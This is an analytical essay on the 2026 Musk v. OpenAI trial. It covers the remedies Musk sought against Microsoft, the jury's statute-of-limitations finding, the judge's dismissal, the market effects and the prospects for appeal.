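Fortune and other outlets continued to report that Musk wanted up to $134 billion for the nonprofit. Only $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion of that, Microsoft's share, would have come from outside the nonprofit. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman to surrender their gains, but Wazzan had not calculated them. Microsoft was now the only defendant with both a calculated gain and a reason to pay it to the nonprofit.

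The change might also have increased the amount Microsoft could lose. Wazzan had counted only the 50% to 75% of Microsoft's gains that he credited to Musk, which made sense only while Musk was to receive the award. A charity claiming for itself had no reason to accept that limit. At the October 2025 valuation, Microsoft's stake was worth about $121 billion more than it had invested, and "all ill-gotten gains" could in principle have included most of that. However, Musk's lawyers named no new figure, and they would have had to show how much of the increase the breach had caused.

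OpenAI called the notice a "legal ambush". At the March hearing, the judge had asked Musk's lawyer whether Musk sought the same remedy on all his claims, and the lawyer had said yes. OpenAI also argued that Musk was now suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already ruled he could not do. The complaint about timing was fair, though Musk's January notice had mentioned a possible injunction. The argument about standing was weaker. The judge had allowed Musk to sue as a donor under a California law that lets a qualified plaintiff "correct" or "otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust, and restoring money to the trust is an obvious remedy.

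### What a reversal would have meant for Microsoft

Musk called undoing OpenAI's for-profit conversion his most fundamental request. He also wanted a permanent order requiring OpenAI to keep its research open, with the court supervising future product releases and financings. Such an order could have made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models much less valuable, because competitors might have had the same research for free.

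Musk's lawyers did not explain what would happen to Microsoft's shares. The simplest reversal would have cancelled the October 2025 exchange and restored Microsoft's capped rights to profits. By 2026 the three caps would have totalled about $118 billion, including two annual increases in the largest. The total assumes Microsoft had drawn no profits and excludes the small interest it bought in late 2024.

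Musk also asked the court to restore OpenAI as a charity that "operates as the nonprofit it was intended to be". Read literally, this request could have ended the for-profit business and left Microsoft no profits to share. Microsoft's best claim might then have been for the return of its money.

| Outcome | What Microsoft would have held | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring stands | About 27% of OpenAI, without a cap | $135 billion in October 2025; about $230 billion at the March 2026 valuation |
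| Only the 2025 exchange reversed | Capped rights to profits | At most about $118 billion, if OpenAI earned enough to pay it |
| For-profit business ended | Perhaps a claim for its investment | $13.75 billion |

The capped rights would have been worth well under $118 billion, because the payments might have come many years later or not at all. Rising 20% a year, the caps would not have passed $230 billion until January 2031.

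A reversal would have cost Microsoft far more than Wazzan's award, since even his high estimate was less than a fifth of the $135 billion stake. If Microsoft had paid that estimate in shares at the same valuation, its holding would have fallen from 27% to about 22%. Musk could not simply have added the two remedies together, because Wazzan had calculated Microsoft's gains from its share of the restructured company, which a reversal would have taken away.

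A full reversal might also have cancelled OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment and revived the old AGI limit on Microsoft's rights, although Microsoft would have regained its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business.

Gonzalez Rogers probably would not have gone so far. Musk's lawyers cited antitrust cases in which courts had broken up completed mergers, including one where the plaintiff sued four years after the merger closed. But Musk had not tried to stop the restructuring when OpenAI announced its terms in September 2025, and he did not amend his complaint after the restructuring closed. Musk's own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, testified that he was concerned with "earlier" restructurings. OpenAI also said that many other parties had since arranged their affairs around the new structure. Ordering Microsoft to pay the nonprofit would have disturbed far fewer of them.

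### The remedies hearing

Gonzalez Rogers had not decided how far Musk could pursue the non-monetary remedies when the jury prepared to deliberate. According to Local News Matters, she scheduled a damages hearing, without a jury, to begin on Monday 18 May, the same day deliberations were to start. Ilya Strebulaev, a Stanford finance professor, had already submitted written testimony rebutting Wazzan for OpenAI, and Jonathan Arnold of Compass Lexecon had done the same for Microsoft, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), the economics consultancy that worked for the defence.

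The jury cut the hearing short that morning when it returned its verdict after less than two hours of deliberation. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims without deciding what Microsoft had gained from the alleged breach or whether she could have undone the restructuring.

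## The time limit and the dismissal

The jurors decided only whether Musk had waited too long to sue. A statute of limitations gives a plaintiff a fixed number of years to file a lawsuit. In California the clock normally starts when the last element of the claim occurs, so if a trustee breaks the terms of a trust in March and the loss follows in June, the clock starts in June. Under the discovery rule, if the plaintiff had no way of knowing about the wrong, the clock starts when he discovers it or has reason to.

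A plaintiff doesn't need to know much for the time limit to start running. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled against a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. By 1978 the daughter suspected that someone had wronged her, but she could not identify the company that had made the pills, and she did not sue until 1981. The court held that the one-year time limit then in force began when she had that suspicion. A plaintiff who suspects wrongdoing, in the ordinary sense of the word, has to look for the facts.

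Musk's own suspicion could therefore make his claim too late, even though suspicion on Microsoft's part was not enough to make it liable.

### Three cutoff dates

Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, two for unjust enrichment and three for aiding and abetting, according to Local News Matters. The cutoff date for each claim was that many years before the day Musk sued the defendant. If he knew or should have known of a claim before its cutoff date, he had sued too late.

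| Claim | Defendant | Date of suit | Period | Cutoff date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI defendants | 5 August 2024 | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI defendants | 5 August 2024 | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

Unjust enrichment had the shorter period because Musk based the claim on an alleged implied agreement with OpenAI, and California allows two years for claims on unwritten agreements. An unjust enrichment claim based on fraud would have had three years, but his side gave up that version at the hearing, according to the January ruling on FindLaw.

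Musk added Microsoft 101 days after he sued OpenAI, so Microsoft's cutoff date is 101 days later than the one for the trust claim. Under the federal rules, a claim against a new defendant normally takes the original filing date only if the plaintiff left that defendant out by mistake. Musk could not easily claim a mistake, because his lawyers had been calling OpenAI a subsidiary of Microsoft since February 2024.

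Local News Matters gives Microsoft's cutoff date correctly as 14 November 2021, but a few paragraphs later gives it as 14 November 2022. The second date is a misprint. In the same paragraph, Microsoft's lawyer argues that a claim Musk knew of in September 2020 was "more than a year too late", but a 2022 cutoff would have made it more than two years late. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), which summarised the verdict form, also put the date in November 2021.

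### What Musk knew by 2019

Before the trial, in its October 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had brought his fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment claims too late. It challenged the charitable trust claim only on other grounds. Microsoft's motion contested what the company had known, so the January ruling did not address whether Musk had sued Microsoft in time.

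OpenAI offered Judge Gonzalez Rogers two dates on which Musk might have discovered the alleged fraud. The first was in 2017, when, by his own testimony, he began to suspect that he was being "swindled" and stopped his quarterly gifts. She was not persuaded that this settled the matter, because Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk afterwards and he had kept paying OpenAI's rent.

The second date, in 2019, was harder for Musk to explain. Altman sent him a term sheet for OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company, on 31 August 2018, and sent a draft of its public announcement on 6 March 2019. Musk replied to neither. On 11 March, after seeing press coverage, he asked Altman to be "explicit that I have no financial interest" in the for-profit arm. Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment that July.

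Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that its disclosures were "bare bones". Altman had assured him in the March message that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the profit cap was, or that the nonprofit was handing over nearly all its intellectual property.

These omissions support Musk's claim that he did not know the full extent of the change, but they are weaker evidence that he had no reason to ask. A donor who gave on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit would want to study a term sheet for its for-profit company, and Musk had the sheet almost three years before the first cutoff date.

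Gonzalez Rogers still left the dispute to the jury. She quoted a precedent under which a defendant faces an "extremely difficult burden" when trying to win before trial on the question of when someone had notice of a fraud. Daily Journal reported that she had also refused earlier to dismiss the suit as filed too late, because the two sides disputed the facts.

### The tweet of September 2020

On 24 September 2020 Musk reacted on Twitter to reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's GPT-3 model. "This does seem like the opposite of open," he wrote. "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." He had made his last payment to OpenAI ten days earlier.

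Musk's own lawyers had filed the tweet as evidence when they opposed Microsoft's request for summary judgment, along with the notes of the October 2020 meeting at which Microsoft's executives discussed Musk's views. At trial, Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen used the tweet against him. Cohen returned to it throughout the case, and according to Piedmont Exedra he ended his closing argument by telling the jurors to "just remember the tweet."

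If Musk knew or suspected enough on the day he wrote it, the three-year time limit expired on 24 September 2023. He sued the OpenAI defendants more than ten months after that date and Microsoft almost 14 months after it. Even the state lawsuit that he filed and withdrew in 2024 was about five months too late. Cohen's argument therefore did not depend on Musk's delay in adding Microsoft.

The tweet is close to the case Musk later brought. "The opposite of open" describes a failure to meet one of the two conditions he said he had attached to his gifts. "Captured by Microsoft" names the company he would sue and resembles the line in his 2024 complaint that Microsoft was now OpenAI.

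The tweet is still a short reaction to a news story, hedged with "seem" and "essentially", and it mentions neither Musk's donations nor any promise. He could have thought OpenAI was going badly wrong without thinking it had broken a duty to him. But that distinction does not help him much under *Jolly*, because the limitation period can start before a plaintiff has worked out his legal theory. The tweet is much weaker evidence that he thought OpenAI had broken his other condition, that it remain a nonprofit, because a nonprofit can sell an exclusive licence without giving up that status.

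### Two deals Musk accepted and one he did not

Musk replied that nothing before 2023 had amounted to a breach. In the closing argument reported by Piedmont Exedra, his lawyer Steven Molo said Musk had no objection to Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 investments, because they limited Microsoft's returns and the amounts were in line with what Musk thought appropriate. Molo distinguished these from the third deal, which was larger and gave away more of OpenAI's technology.

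According to Molo, Musk learned the terms of that deal in late 2022. In January, Musk's side had said he learned them in 2023, when the companies announced the deal. Either date would have put all three claims within the time limit.

The size of the third deal supports Molo's distinction, since $10 billion was more than three times the first two investments combined. The cap on returns supports it less, because Microsoft's 2023 rights were also capped, at a multiple that started at the same level as in 2021 and did not begin to grow until 2025. The caps lasted until the 2025 restructuring, although Daily Journal described Musk as arguing that the 2023 investment had removed them.

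Musk had more trouble with his argument about openness, because the exclusive licences had begun in 2019. He could not easily say he had been content with the early partnership, since he had publicly attacked the GPT-3 licence within days of its announcement in 2020. He could say only that the fault he complained about then was less serious than the one he sued over.

Musk probably did not accept the 2021 investment at the time, either. The public first heard of it in January 2023, so unless someone had told him privately, he formed his view of it afterwards. The defendants therefore could not easily cite that round as a warning he had ignored, and they relied on what he had seen between 2017 and 2020. WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* concluded from the trial evidence that his doubts began before the 2023 date he gave in testimony.

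### Denying a claim and calling it late

Cohen told the jury in one speech that Musk's gifts had no conditions and that Musk had known by 2020 that he had a claim. Local News Matters called this argument "delicate", though not completely contradictory.

The two positions are consistent if the second is conditional, meaning that Musk knew the relevant facts by 2020 if OpenAI's conduct was a breach. If there was no breach, he never had a case. A defendant can argue both, because saying that a claim is late does not admit that it is true. For example, a driver accused of denting a parked car can deny it and also argue that the owner has blamed him for ten years without suing.

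Cohen's two arguments were harder to reconcile on the evidence than in logic. To show that Musk sued too late, he had to stress how closed OpenAI already looked in 2020 and how dependent it was on Microsoft. But he also had to argue that a careful investor would have seen nothing wrong in the same events, to show that Microsoft was innocent. His best answer was that Musk knew what he had been promised and Microsoft did not. A donor who read about an exclusive licence could see that OpenAI had broken his terms, but an investor who read the same news would not learn that those terms existed.

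Musk had the opposite difficulty, because two of his best exhibits on Microsoft's knowledge, Scott's email about the donors and the notes of the October 2020 meeting, dated from before November 2021. The more clearly they showed that outsiders could see a breach, the harder it was to explain why Musk had not seen one, even though he knew the terms of his own gifts. The February 2022 plan to end the nonprofit's control avoided this problem because it was private and came after the cutoff.

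### Two answers out of eight

The verdict form had eight questions, starting with the time limit. Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, described how the jurors worked through it on Monday 18 May 2026. Question 1 was whether Musk had brought the charitable trust claim too late. They ticked "yes", so under the form's instructions they skipped the question of who had breached the trust. Question 3 was whether he had brought the unjust enrichment claim too late, and they ticked "yes" again.

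Following the form's instructions, the jurors then skipped the remaining questions. They did not consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach, nor did they consider two further defences, laches and unclean hands. Laches defeats a plaintiff whose unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant, and unclean hands defeats one who has himself behaved badly in the matter. According to Law360, OpenAI said that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

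MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) confirmed that the jurors needed to answer only two of the eight questions. Daily Journal mistakenly wrote that they never got past the first. Neither of the two questions they answered was about Microsoft, and they never had to apply the form's separate cutoff date for the claim against the company.

The jurors also did not have to say what Musk had known or when. They may have relied on the 2018 term sheet, the 2019 announcement, the tweet, or some combination, and different jurors may have relied on different evidence. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported a finding that Musk was aware of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict form contains no such finding. A "yes" to Question 1 meant that Musk knew or should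 have known of his claim before the first cutoff date, which fell in 2021.

The jury reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. That was quick after three weeks of evidence, but the first question was fairly narrow, and Microsoft's lawyer had just finished with a one-line answer to it. WIRED reported that several jurors had also expressed unfavourable views of Musk before the lawyers selected them.

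### How the judge dismissed the claims

Judges traditionally decide claims about trusts and the surrender of profits without a jury. The federal rules let a judge seat an advisory jury for such claims, but she still has to make her own findings of fact. Judges seldom use advisory juries. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said that a jury helps make the outcome of a trial legitimate, although an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court.

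Gonzalez Rogers had indicated that she would probably follow the jury's decision. After the verdict, she said, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict" (Michigan Public, 2026). ANI, citing CNN, reported that she confirmed the court accepted the jury's findings "as its own".

She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, which was why she was prepared to dismiss the claims on the spot. WIRED reported that she also told the lawyers the issue had been important enough to deserve a trial. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, cited CNBC's report that she dismissed the trust and unjust enrichment claims "as untimely".

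She dismissed the claim against Microsoft orally at the same time and said a short written ruling would follow, according to Law360. None of the press accounts quotes a separate reason for this dismissal. She could have found that Musk missed the deadline for suing Microsoft, or that, with the trust claim gone, there was no longer a breach for Microsoft to have aided. Only the first would be a finding about when Musk knew of Microsoft's part.

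Many reports credited the jury with a decision that the judge had made. GeekWire wrote that the jury rejected the claim against Microsoft as too late, and Daily Journal wrote that the jury had found in the company's favour on that ground. According to Ars Technica and the subheading of *Sam Altman beat Elon Musk in the AI world's biggest courtroom battle* (Tolomia, 2026), the jury found Microsoft not liable. Microsoft encouraged the confusion by welcoming "the jury's decision to dismiss these claims as untimely". Its law firm, Dechert, was more careful, announcing that the jury had found for OpenAI and its founders and that the judge had then dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

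### The reactions

Microsoft said that the facts and the timeline had "long been clear" and that it remained committed to its work with OpenAI. Musk's lawyers said they intended to appeal. Molo pointed out in an email to the Daily Journal that there had been no finding on breach of charitable trust, a claim for which he thought Musk had strong evidence.

Musk responded more angrily, writing on X that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and that the only question was "WHEN they did it", which assumes the answer to questions the jurors had not decided. He called Gonzalez Rogers an activist judge who had used the jury as a "fig leaf". That is hard to reconcile with his side accepting her proposal for an advisory jury in April.

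Musk's more serious complaint was that the judge had allowed people to loot charities if they could "keep the looting quiet for a few years". The discovery rule exists to prevent that. If OpenAI had hidden a breach so well that Musk had no reason to suspect it, the three-year limit would not have started to run. The jury's answer meant that he had known or had reason to find out.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, objected to Musk's side calling the decision a "technicality." "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one," he told reporters, arguing that it showed Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. Savitt was right that the jurors had to weigh evidence about what Musk knew. But the verdict form had no question about why he had waited, and a donor who had simply failed to read a term sheet would also have lost.

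### When the claim against the main wrongdoer is too late

A finding that Musk sued OpenAI too late does not automatically protect a company accused of helping it. A statute of limitations removes the right to sue a particular defendant, but it does not undo any wrong that occurred. Suppose a beneficiary learns in 2016 that a trustee has stolen from a trust, lets the three-year time limit pass, and finds out in 2020 that a bank knowingly helped. The beneficiary can no longer sue the trustee, but can still sue the bank unless the time limit for that claim also started in 2016.

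California courts usually start the two clocks together. The plaintiff in *Jolly* could not identify the manufacturer, but she lost because she had known enough to begin looking. In *Bernson v. Browning-Ferris Industries* (1994), a Los Angeles councilman sued over an anonymous dossier attacking him. The state's Supreme Court repeated that a plaintiff's ignorance of who wronged him does not delay the start of the clock, but it made an exception for a defendant who deliberately hides his identity.

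*Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005) is more favorable to plaintiffs. A patient sued her surgeon after a stomach operation went wrong, and learned only from the surgeon's testimony that a surgical stapler might have been defective. The court held that she could still have time to sue the manufacturer if she had no earlier reason to suspect the stapler. A defective product was a different kind of wrong from careless surgery, so discovering one did not necessarily give her reason to suspect the other.

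Musk could not have used the exception in *Bernson*, because Microsoft had publicly announced its first investment and his tweet named the company. *Fox* would have helped him more, because aiding and abetting depends on the helper's knowledge, and much of the evidence of Microsoft's knowledge was in its internal emails. He could have argued that in 2020 he suspected OpenAI of a breach but had no reason to think Microsoft knew of it.

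The argument would probably have failed. Knowingly paying for a breach of trust is much more closely connected to the breach than a faulty surgical stapler is to a surgeon's mistake, and when Musk wrote that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, he presumably already suspected both the breach and Microsoft's part in it. In his 2024 complaint, he also inferred Microsoft's knowledge largely from the size of its investment, and he could have drawn much the same inference from the $1 billion investment that Microsoft announced in 2019.

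If both time limits ran from when Musk learned of the breach, a "yes" on the trust claim made the claim against Microsoft late as well, because the trust claim's cutoff (5 August 2021) was earlier than the Microsoft claim's (14 November 2021). It was therefore reasonable for the form to let the jurors stop there. If Musk had sued Microsoft first and OpenAI some months later, the order of the cutoffs would have been reversed, and the jurors would have had to consider Microsoft's date separately even after a "yes" on the trust claim.

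An experiment by Local News Matters shows how easy it is to miss this. Before the verdict, its reporters gave three chatbots the jury instructions, the verdict form and their own coverage, and asked them to fill in the form. Claude and ChatGPT both found the claim against Microsoft too late and the claims against OpenAI in time. If knowing of the breach was enough to start both limitation periods, that result would require Musk to have learned of the breach in the 101 days between the two cutoff dates. Neither side said he had. The tweet came before both dates, so learning of the breach from it would have made the claims against both defendants late.

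The January 2023 deal is a bigger problem for the defendants. Musk sued OpenAI 19 months after it and Microsoft 22 months after it, well within three years, and he could not have known about the contract in 2021 because it had not yet been signed. California law sometimes treats repeated wrongs separately. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), which Gonzalez Rogers had cited in January on the discovery rule, a copy shop owner noticed overcharges on his leased machines but waited years to sue. The California Supreme Court held that each new overcharge had its own time limit, so he could still claim for the recent ones.

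On that approach, Musk could have conceded that he was too late to sue over 2019 and sued only over 2023, as a new breach with new help from Microsoft. Molo's closing argument was riskier. He told the jurors that the early deals were acceptable, so the whole case depended on their believing that Musk had seen nothing seriously wrong before the third deal, and the tweet was evidence that he had seen a serious problem earlier.

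The jury's answer to Question 1 ruled out liability over the 2023 deal for both defendants. The jurors found that the trust claim against OpenAI was out of time, but it would have been at least partly in time if the deal had been a separate breach. They must have seen the deal as a later stage of a change that Musk knew about, or should have known about, by August 2021. There is a good case for that view, because the for-profit company, the transfer of the nonprofit's staff and technology, Microsoft's first exclusive licence and its vote on major decisions all dated from 2019.

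This step is also the most doubtful in the result, because a $10 billion contract that widened Microsoft's rights is not obviously the same wrong as a $1 billion contract signed more than three years earlier. If the 2023 deal was a separate breach, the finding that ended the case against OpenAI was mistaken. In that case, Microsoft's own cutoff date would not have protected Microsoft, because the deal also came after that date, by 14 months.

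## The legal overhang on the partnership

After the dismissal, several commentators wrote that it had removed a legal overhang, an unresolved legal risk that lowers a company's value or restricts its plans. A homeowner has a similar problem when a neighbour claims part of the garden. Even if the claim is weak, buyers will offer less for the house and a bank may refuse to lend against it until a court rejects the claim.

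While the case was open, Microsoft risked being ordered to pay the OpenAI nonprofit a sum that Musk's expert put at $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion. The court might also have undone the October 2025 restructuring, and with it Microsoft's 27% stake, worth about $230 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. It was also uncertain what legal form OpenAI would have and whether it could list its shares on a stock market.

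It was also uncertain who would lead OpenAI. Fortune reported before the trial that Musk wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. Microsoft had offered to hire both men during the board crisis of November 2023, which suggests that it thought a great deal depended on them.

### What commentators said about the verdict

Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, said on 18 May 2026, the day of the verdict, that it had removed a significant overhang to a possible initial public offering (IPO), OpenAI's first sale of shares to the public. He called it "a huge win for Altman and OpenAI". *OpenAI defeats Musk's lawsuit, removes obstacle to IPO*, the Reuters report in the Miami Herald that quoted him, added that an IPO could value OpenAI at $1 trillion.

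Ives's point about a listing is easy to accept. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its main risks, so OpenAI would have had to warn buyers that a court might turn it back into a nonprofit. But Ives was talking about OpenAI, so his remark is not evidence that the lawsuit had held down Microsoft's shares.

Two weaker sources did apply the idea to Microsoft. A trading tip published with *Elon Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as Jury backs Sam Altman* (Ananthu C U, 2026), on the financial news site Invezz, recommended buying Microsoft's shares on the grounds that Musk's defeat had removed "a major overhang" on OpenAI's restructuring and possible IPO. According to the tip, this would help Microsoft keep earning money from Azure and OpenAI together, and the main risk was a successful appeal or a new lawsuit.

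An unsigned note on the market-analysis site AllMind dealt more directly with Microsoft's own risks. It described the case as a "low-probability but high-disruption" threat to Microsoft's access to the most advanced AI models. The note predicted that the verdict would "modestly" reduce a discount in Microsoft's share price, especially if investors had worried that OpenAI's legal problems would spread to Microsoft. If they had never worried about this, there was little discount to remove.

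Ives's overhang could still have affected Microsoft as a shareholder. A listing would give Microsoft's stake a market price and make the shares easier to sell. At a valuation of $1 trillion, 27% of OpenAI would be worth $270 billion before dilution from new shares, about $40 billion more than in March. But Microsoft would own the stake even if OpenAI never listed, so a delay would cost it much less than a court order cancelling the shares. An IPO would also give OpenAI more money to spend with other suppliers, which could make it less dependent on Microsoft.

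### What Microsoft's share price could show

The verdict came on a Monday morning in Oakland while US stock markets were open, so traders could react within minutes. But even if investors had priced the risk correctly, the effect on Microsoft's shares would probably have been too small to detect.

A rough calculation shows why. To win against Microsoft, Musk had to persuade the court on several points, including that OpenAI had breached a trust, that Microsoft knew of the breach and that he had sued in time. Suppose he had an even chance on each of those three. If they were independent, he would have won on all of them one time in eight, or 12.5%. Suppose also that after one in five of those wins the judge would have reversed the restructuring, a 2.5% chance overall. Treating the payment and the reversal as separate risks gives these expected losses:

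| Outcome for Microsoft | Loss | Assumed chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment at the high estimate | $25.1 billion | 12.5% | $3.1 billion |
| Stake replaced by the old capped rights | At least $112 billion | 2.5% | At least $2.8 billion |

The expected total is about $6 billion, or 0.2% of Microsoft's value of roughly $3 trillion. Microsoft's shares often move by more than that in a day for no obvious reason. If the court had ended OpenAI's for-profit business and left Microsoft with only a claim for its original investment, Microsoft would have lost about $216 billion. Using that figure for the reversal raises the expected total to $8.5 billion, which is still less than 0.3% of Microsoft's value.

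These chances are assumptions, and the true ones may have been lower, because some of Musk's best evidence of Microsoft's knowledge also weakened his case on the time limit for suing. But the calculation leaves out OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services, which a full reversal might have cancelled. Microsoft's lost profit would have been smaller than that lost revenue.

A 2% move in Microsoft's share price on 18 May would therefore be weak evidence of the lawsuit's effect. Investors had also been adjusting their views throughout the three-week trial, so the price may already have reflected an expected win for the defendants by the time the jury returned.

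Microsoft's financial reports do not directly measure the overhang. Under US accounting rules, a company records a loss from a lawsuit when the loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. It must also disclose a significant loss that is reasonably possible, but need not disclose one it considers remote. A small chance of losing a $230 billion stake could therefore worry shareholders without requiring Microsoft to record or disclose a loss.

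The companies' behaviour is better evidence of whether the case restricted their plans. They completed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, more than a year after Musk filed his federal suit. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, a month before the trial. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their partnership on 27 April, before any juror had heard evidence. The lawsuit may have made these deals more expensive or slower to negotiate, but it did not prevent them. The IPO is therefore the plan it was most likely to have delayed, which supports Ives's narrower claim.

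### The agreement of 27 April 2026

On the day jury selection began, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an amended partnership. According to GeekWire, the main changes were that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive, OpenAI became free to offer its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue.

A non-exclusive licence lets Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models in its own products, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to Microsoft's competitors. Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Azure, moved the next day to offer OpenAI's models to its customers. OpenAI can also use other clouds, which ended what remained of Azure's exclusivity.

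It would be easy to credit the verdict with this new freedom, because both changed the partnership's prospects within a month. But Amazon made its move on 28 April, almost three weeks before the jury returned. The two events had different effects:

| | Amendment of 27 April | Dismissal of 18 May |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Became non-exclusive | No change |
| OpenAI's choice of cloud | Any provider | No change |
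| Revenue sharing | Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI | No change |
| Payment to the nonprofit | No change | Unlikely unless Musk wins an appeal |
| Reversal of the restructuring | No change | Unlikely unless Musk wins an appeal |
| Antitrust claims | Fewer exclusive terms left to challenge | Still pending |

The amendment saves Microsoft the revenue-share payments, but Azure loses customers who chose it only for OpenAI's models. Microsoft recovers some of that loss through its shares in OpenAI. If sales on other clouds raised OpenAI's value by $100 billion, Microsoft's 27% stake would gain $27 billion before dilution. Microsoft could not have counted on a comparable gain under the capped rights it held until October 2025. This makes the looser partnership easier to understand, because Microsoft no longer had to keep OpenAI's business on Azure to benefit from OpenAI's growth.

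Given the date of the announcement, the companies may have wanted to end the exclusive licence before the trial. That would not have helped them much at trial, because Musk's claim against Microsoft was about what the company had done by January 2023, and giving up exclusive rights three years later could not change that. The amendment could have mattered more at the remedies stage, since the judge would have had fewer exclusive rights to cancel. But OpenAI's commercial interest in selling through Amazon is enough to explain the amendment, and the lawsuit may not have affected the timing.

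The amendment would not have satisfied Musk's demand for openness, because selling access to models through two clouds does not make the models or the research behind them public.

By the time of the verdict, Microsoft and OpenAI had a less exclusive partnership than the one Musk sued over, and the dismissal did not restore the rights Microsoft had given up.

### Musk's request for an early appeal

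Musk announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. GeekWire reported that in court that day, his lawyer Steven Molo had only preserved the right to appeal and had not decided how to proceed. The Decoder (2026) prematurely reported in its headline that Musk "appeals".

Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to make an interlocutory appeal, which goes ahead while the rest of the case continues. He needed permission because a party in federal court normally has to wait until the judge has dealt with the whole case, and the phase-two claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still before her. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told The American Lawyer, in an interview published on 22 May 2026, that OpenAI opposed the request. No later development in the appeal is known.

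A judge can allow an early appeal in two main ways. She can enter a final judgment on the claims that are already resolved if there is no good reason to make the losing side wait. Or she can refer a disputed question of law to the appeals court if the answer could shorten the case. The second option suits Musk poorly because the jury's finding was one of fact, about what he knew and when.

If Gonzalez Rogers refuses permission for an immediate appeal, the overhang could last longer, because an appeal on the trust claims would have to wait for the rest of the case, which she had not expected to be ready for trial before 2027. OpenAI accepted the possible delay when it opposed the request. This is weak evidence that it thought the remaining legal risk was small, since a company that urgently needed to remove the last doubt before an IPO might have preferred a quick appeal. But OpenAI may also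 have wanted to avoid fighting in two courts at once.

### Why the finding on timing is hard to overturn

Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers after the verdict that Musk might have a hard time on appeal because whether he had sued too late was a question of fact, the Miami Herald reported.

Appeals courts decide legal questions afresh but defer heavily to the trial court on facts, because the trial court saw the witnesses and they see only transcripts and exhibits. When a judge decides the case herself, they can reject a factual finding only if it is "clearly erroneous". Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, so an appeals court would be reviewing her own finding under that standard.

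The US Supreme Court explained how strict this test is in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). A trial judge had found that a North Carolina city's hiring committee discriminated against a woman when it chose a man to run the city's recreation programme. An appeals court read the same evidence differently and reversed the finding, but the Supreme Court restored it. The Court held that when the evidence allows two reasonable readings, a trial judge's choice between them cannot be clearly wrong.

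Musk's September 2020 tweet can be read in at least two ways, so the Ninth Circuit might read it as a passing complaint and still have to uphold the dismissal. Musk would have to show that the finding was unreasonable given all the evidence, not just the tweet.

Musk would have a better chance with a legal argument, the most promising being that the $10 billion deal of January 2023 was a separate breach with its own three-year time limit. Whether California law allows that is partly a legal question, which the Ninth Circuit would decide for itself. But appeals courts usually refuse to consider arguments a party did not make at trial. Molo told the jurors the earlier deals were acceptable, so Musk would need to show that his lawyers had also argued for a separate breach, for example when the two sides discussed the jury instructions.

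If the judge's written ruling is short, Musk could also challenge it as poorly explained, because an appeals court can send a case back when the findings are too brief to review. But she could then write fuller findings and reach the same result, so this challenge would be more likely to delay the dismissal than to reverse it.

Microsoft's remaining legal risk depends largely on why the judge dismissed the claim against it. If she dismissed it because no breach remained for Microsoft to have aided, reviving the trust claim would probably revive the claim against Microsoft too. If she found that Musk had missed the separate deadline for suing Microsoft, he would also have to overturn that finding.

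Even a complete win on appeal would not make Microsoft liable. Musk would return to the trial court and still have to prove the trust, the breach and Microsoft's knowledge, probably without his fraud claims against the OpenAI defendants. Fortune reported that the judge dropped claims three days before jury selection because Musk asked her to "streamline" the case, and courts seldom let a party appeal a decision it requested.

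### The antitrust claims

The dismissal did not affect phase two, which includes xAI's antitrust claims. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026), a commentary published the day after the verdict, suggested that people might remember the dispute as the first antitrust case of the AI era "even though antitrust appears nowhere in the complaint". The complaint in fact contained several antitrust claims, but the jurors heard none of them at trial.

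The commentary was right that the antitrust claims matter to the partnership because they raise the important question of whether the leading AI developers will become independent competitors or stay dependent on the large technology companies for money and computing. These claims challenge the relationship between OpenAI and Microsoft more directly than the trust claim, which was about what OpenAI owed its donors.

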